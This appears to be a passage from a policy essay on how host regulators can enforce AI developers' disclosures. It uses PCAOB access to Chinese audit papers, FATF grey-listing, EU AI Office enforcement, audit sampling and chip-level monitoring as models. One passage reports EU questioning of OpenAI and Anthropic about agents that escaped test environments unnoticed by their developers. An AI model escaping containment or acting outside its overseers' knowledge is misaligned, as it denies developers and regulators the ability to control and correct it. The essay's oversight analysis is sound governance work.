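When the PCAOB announced the breakthrough, it said that access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created". The board had good reason to credit Congress, but the timing supports its claim. Access had taken more than 15 years and an act of Congress, according to the *Statement on PCAOB’s Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022), and the agreement came 20 months after the 2020 law.

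The threat depended first on Chinese companies wanting American capital more than American investors wanted Chinese shares, since those investors had thousands of other shares to buy. A ban would have hurt Americans who already owned Chinese shares, but nothing in the United States would have stopped working. The law also required the SEC to impose the ban once the set number of years had passed, so Beijing could not count on American officials backing down.

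China could also tolerate the American demand, because the Americans wanted to read auditors' papers and did not ask China to change how it regulated companies. Two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina, Sinopec and three other state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their papers were probably among the most sensitive, so Beijing had less to protect after they left.

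The imbalance may be shrinking. *China Bulletin June 9 2026* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, describes Beijing's efforts to build a domestic capital market and address the reasons its technology companies list abroad. American exchanges are also turning small Chinese companies away. Nasdaq found that 143 of 151 Chinese companies would have failed its new listing rules, according to The Business Times' *IPOs of tiny foreign firms nearly vanish in US after pump-and-dump crackdown* (2026). The crackdown targets share-price manipulation and barely affects giants such as Alibaba, but a threat to close the market has less effect on companies that already cannot enter it.

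### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body, deals with the first two questions in the table. Experts from other countries grade each government's laws against 40 recommendations. Since 2013 they have also graded whether the laws work, using evidence such as prosecutions and seized assets. A country with serious failings normally gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, FATF adds it to a public list of countries under increased monitoring, usually called the grey list, and agrees on an action plan with it. FATF also keeps a separate blacklist and calls on other states to take protective measures against the countries on it. Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022 while it worked through 34 tasks.

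Listing a country seems to change its laws. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing in the way FATF required. She attributes much of this to banks, which treat a listed country as a riskier place to do business.

The evidence on grey-listing's financial effects is less consistent. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used bank payment records and found in 2016 that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, with no effect on the payments they sent. But Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, in *Bank Secrecy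 in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (2017), found no consistent effect on banking flows. The studies cover different periods and measure different things, and countries often get listed when investors already have other reasons to leave. The safest reading is that grey-listing has a moderate effect that varies by country.

Governments can also pass the required laws without doing much else. In 2022 FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but admitted that results lagged well behind. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms that set up companies, asking for an untraceable company. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification.

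Firms in tax havens, the main targets of the early lists, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. That supports the complaint that FATF treats countries unequally. FATF has listed some of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa, but through 2025 it had never listed a G7 country. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on finding out who owns companies. Congress passed a law to fix this, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

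A similar body for AI disclosure could help answer the second question, for example by sending a test warning to each national contact at night and timing the reply. Its list would have little effect on the United States, which has most of the developers and needs no reviewer's approval to attract capital. The list might put more pressure on a small state that offered developers a lenient regulator, if insurers and corporate customers took notice.

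### The European Commission's first months of enforcement

The European Commission can check developers directly. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

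The office was to gain 38 more staff and can interview a company's employees, according to the Associated Press report in KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes the office's confidential channel for whistleblowers and its panel of 60 independent experts. Whistleblowers may be the best source for the third question, since employees know which records exist.

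In late August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of recipients. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data had to provide them and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. A company risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, and the office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient.

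On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

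Her last remark points to a weakness in any reporting system. A developer's honest report can still leave out most of what happened if the developer didn't detect it. Inspectors therefore need to check how a company detects incidents as well as whether it reports the ones it finds.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relayed a Euronews report in October that the AI Office was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and noted that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. One argument against applying it is that the Act regulates models on the European market, while some of the incidents involved unreleased models in internal tests. The report of an investigation was probably premature, because on 4 December Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), citing Bloomberg, still described EU investigations of the two companies as expected.

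The Commission's record under its law on large online platforms suggests that penalties will take time. It has supervised those platforms since April 2023 and made preliminary findings of a violation in 20 cases, but it has fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Officials reply that their decisions must survive in court and that they care more about improving services than imposing fines. That is a fair defence when harm develops slowly, but it would be much less persuasive if a model were breaking into hospital computer systems.

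### Auditing the developer

Among the American states, only Illinois will require a yearly independent audit. California relies on its Attorney General and on protection for employees who report dangers.

Illinois has developers pay their own auditors, the arrangement that failed at Enron. The state could reduce the risk by reviewing a sample of the auditors' working papers each year, as the PCAOB does. The FRONTIER Act would go further and license the organisations that verify the largest developers' safeguards.

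A useful audit starts from a claim in the developer's disclosure. If the company says it tests every model with safeguards off, the auditor asks for the dated test records of the last four releases. To check incident reports, the auditor can draw alerts at random from the company's monitoring logs and find out what staff did about each one. If the developer wrongly dismissed 10 per cent of its alerts, a random sample of 50 would have about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of including at least one of them. If it wrongly dismissed only 1 per cent, the chance would be about 39 per cent.

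These odds apply only if the auditor chooses from the original logs. If the developer prepares the list, it can leave out the bad cases, which is why the American inspectors insisted on choosing the audits themselves.

An auditor visiting a company can't see training runs the company conducts elsewhere. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests building on methods that computing providers could use to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Both ideas assume that dangerous models need many chips, and Belfield accepts that his proposals would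 make much less sense if that stopped being true.

### When the home state forbids disclosure

If the EU's AI Office demanded a developer's hacking tests and the US government ordered the company not to hand them over, the company would be in the same position as the Chinese auditors in 2012. The EU could fine the company for obeying its own government, but it still wouldn't have the tests.

The AI Office would do better to narrow its request first. It may need to know which software a model can attack and whether a fix exists, but not how the attack works. It could also ask the American authorities to send the answer, or to let European officials read the records in the United States under agreed limits. The 2022 agreement worked partly because inspectors could read complete papers in Hong Kong while Chinese officials kept a formal role.

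Europeans can also test the models they buy. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, etailment reports, and it doesn't need US permission to test a model already on sale in Europe. But the public version has safeguards. To test the model without them, the Commission would need a separate version from the developer, and the home state could forbid the developer from supplying that too.

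A host should also require developers to state when a foreign order prevents them from answering. Regulators could then distinguish a company that is hiding something from one that is not allowed to speak. A secrecy order might prohibit even this statement, so a company's silence could still have either cause.

### Can the host afford to exclude a model?

Italy tried exclusion at the end of March 2023, when its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access four weeks later after adding privacy notices and an age check. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. More Italians also began using tools to get around internet blocks. The ban worked, but the demands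 were modest and few organisations yet depended on the product.

A hypothetical example shows how dependence changes the threat. Customers in a host country pay a developer €3 billion a year for a model worth €8 billion to them, a gain of €5 billion. A rival charges the same for a model worth €7 billion, which would reduce their gain to €4 billion. Switching all of them to the rival would have a one-time cost of €1 billion. New contracts make up a fifth of the developer's yearly sales, and new customers have no switching costs.

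| Measure, over one year | Host's customers lose | Developer loses in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban, no rival available | €5 billion | €3 billion |
| Full ban, rival available | €2 billion | €3 billion |
| Ban on new contracts only, rival available | €0.2 billion | €0.6 billion |

The threat of a ban is believable when the developer has a rival. Otherwise the ban hurts the host more than the developer, and the developer will probably expect the host to back down. The ban on new contracts harms the host least, and hospitals that already use the model can keep it.

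A home state can forbid all its developers from disclosing. If the United States did this, a host that excluded every American model would also lose the rival it could have switched to, a problem American investors never had with Chinese shares. The host's losses would return to roughly those in the first row unless French or Chinese models were good enough. The threat of exclusion is therefore much more believable against one company that refuses to disclose than against the United States.

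The home state can also threaten the host. The Associated Press reports that EU fines on American technology companies have already irritated President Trump, and describes the EU as deeply reliant on American software. The US government has shown that it can stop a developer from releasing a model to foreigners, so it could withhold a model before the host bans it. A ban also does little about a model whose weights are free to download, because people keep the copies they already have.

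Trager and his co-authors attached a chip ban to certification, and Belfield also proposes one. The ban would be a strong threat against a country that wanted to become a refuge for developers, but it would be useless against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

A host that wants its threat believed has to prepare years ahead. It can keep a second supplier under contract for essential services and pay for staff to practise switching. It can also act with other hosts, as suggested by the earlier example of a bargain between home and host states. Finally, it can write an automatic timetable for sanctions into law, as Congress did in 2020. Governments should be wary of automatic sanctions until they have a second supplier, because the sanctions would take effect even if they cut off the host's own essential services.

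### From a query to exclusion

The steps below would suit a host regulator that doubts a disclosure. Each step needs stronger evidence than the one before because it would do more harm if the regulator were wrong.

| Response | Evidence needed | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Informal query | A press report, a complaint, or two filings that disagree | No answer, or one that conflicts with known facts |
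| Formal request with a deadline | A legal duty to answer and a list of the missing facts | Refusal, an incomplete answer, or a foreign order against disclosure |
| Request to the home authority | A record of what the developer would not or could not supply | The home authority refuses or has never checked |
| Independent test or inspection | A specific reason to doubt the records | Results contradict the disclosure, or somebody blocks access |
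| Published finding | Results that outside experts can check, with the other side's reply | No correction by the announced date |
| Fine, or a halt to government purchases | Proof of a violation that would survive an appeal | The violation continues |
| Ban on new customers | Continued refusal, and a serious risk that the host can't assess without the information | The refusal continues, or the risk grows |
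| Full exclusion | Strong evidence of grave danger, and a tested replacement for essential services | — |

By early December 2026, the Commission had reached the formal request stage with OpenAI and Anthropic. A regulator should be able to skip steps when a model is causing harm, as long as it reviews the decision within days.

If the home government is at fault, the host should skip fining the developer and go straight from the published finding to limits on purchases or new customers. It should say publicly that the company has not broken any promise of its own, and announce beforehand what would end the restriction. The PCAOB withdrew its finding against China within weeks of completing its tests, so Beijing could see that cooperating had worked.
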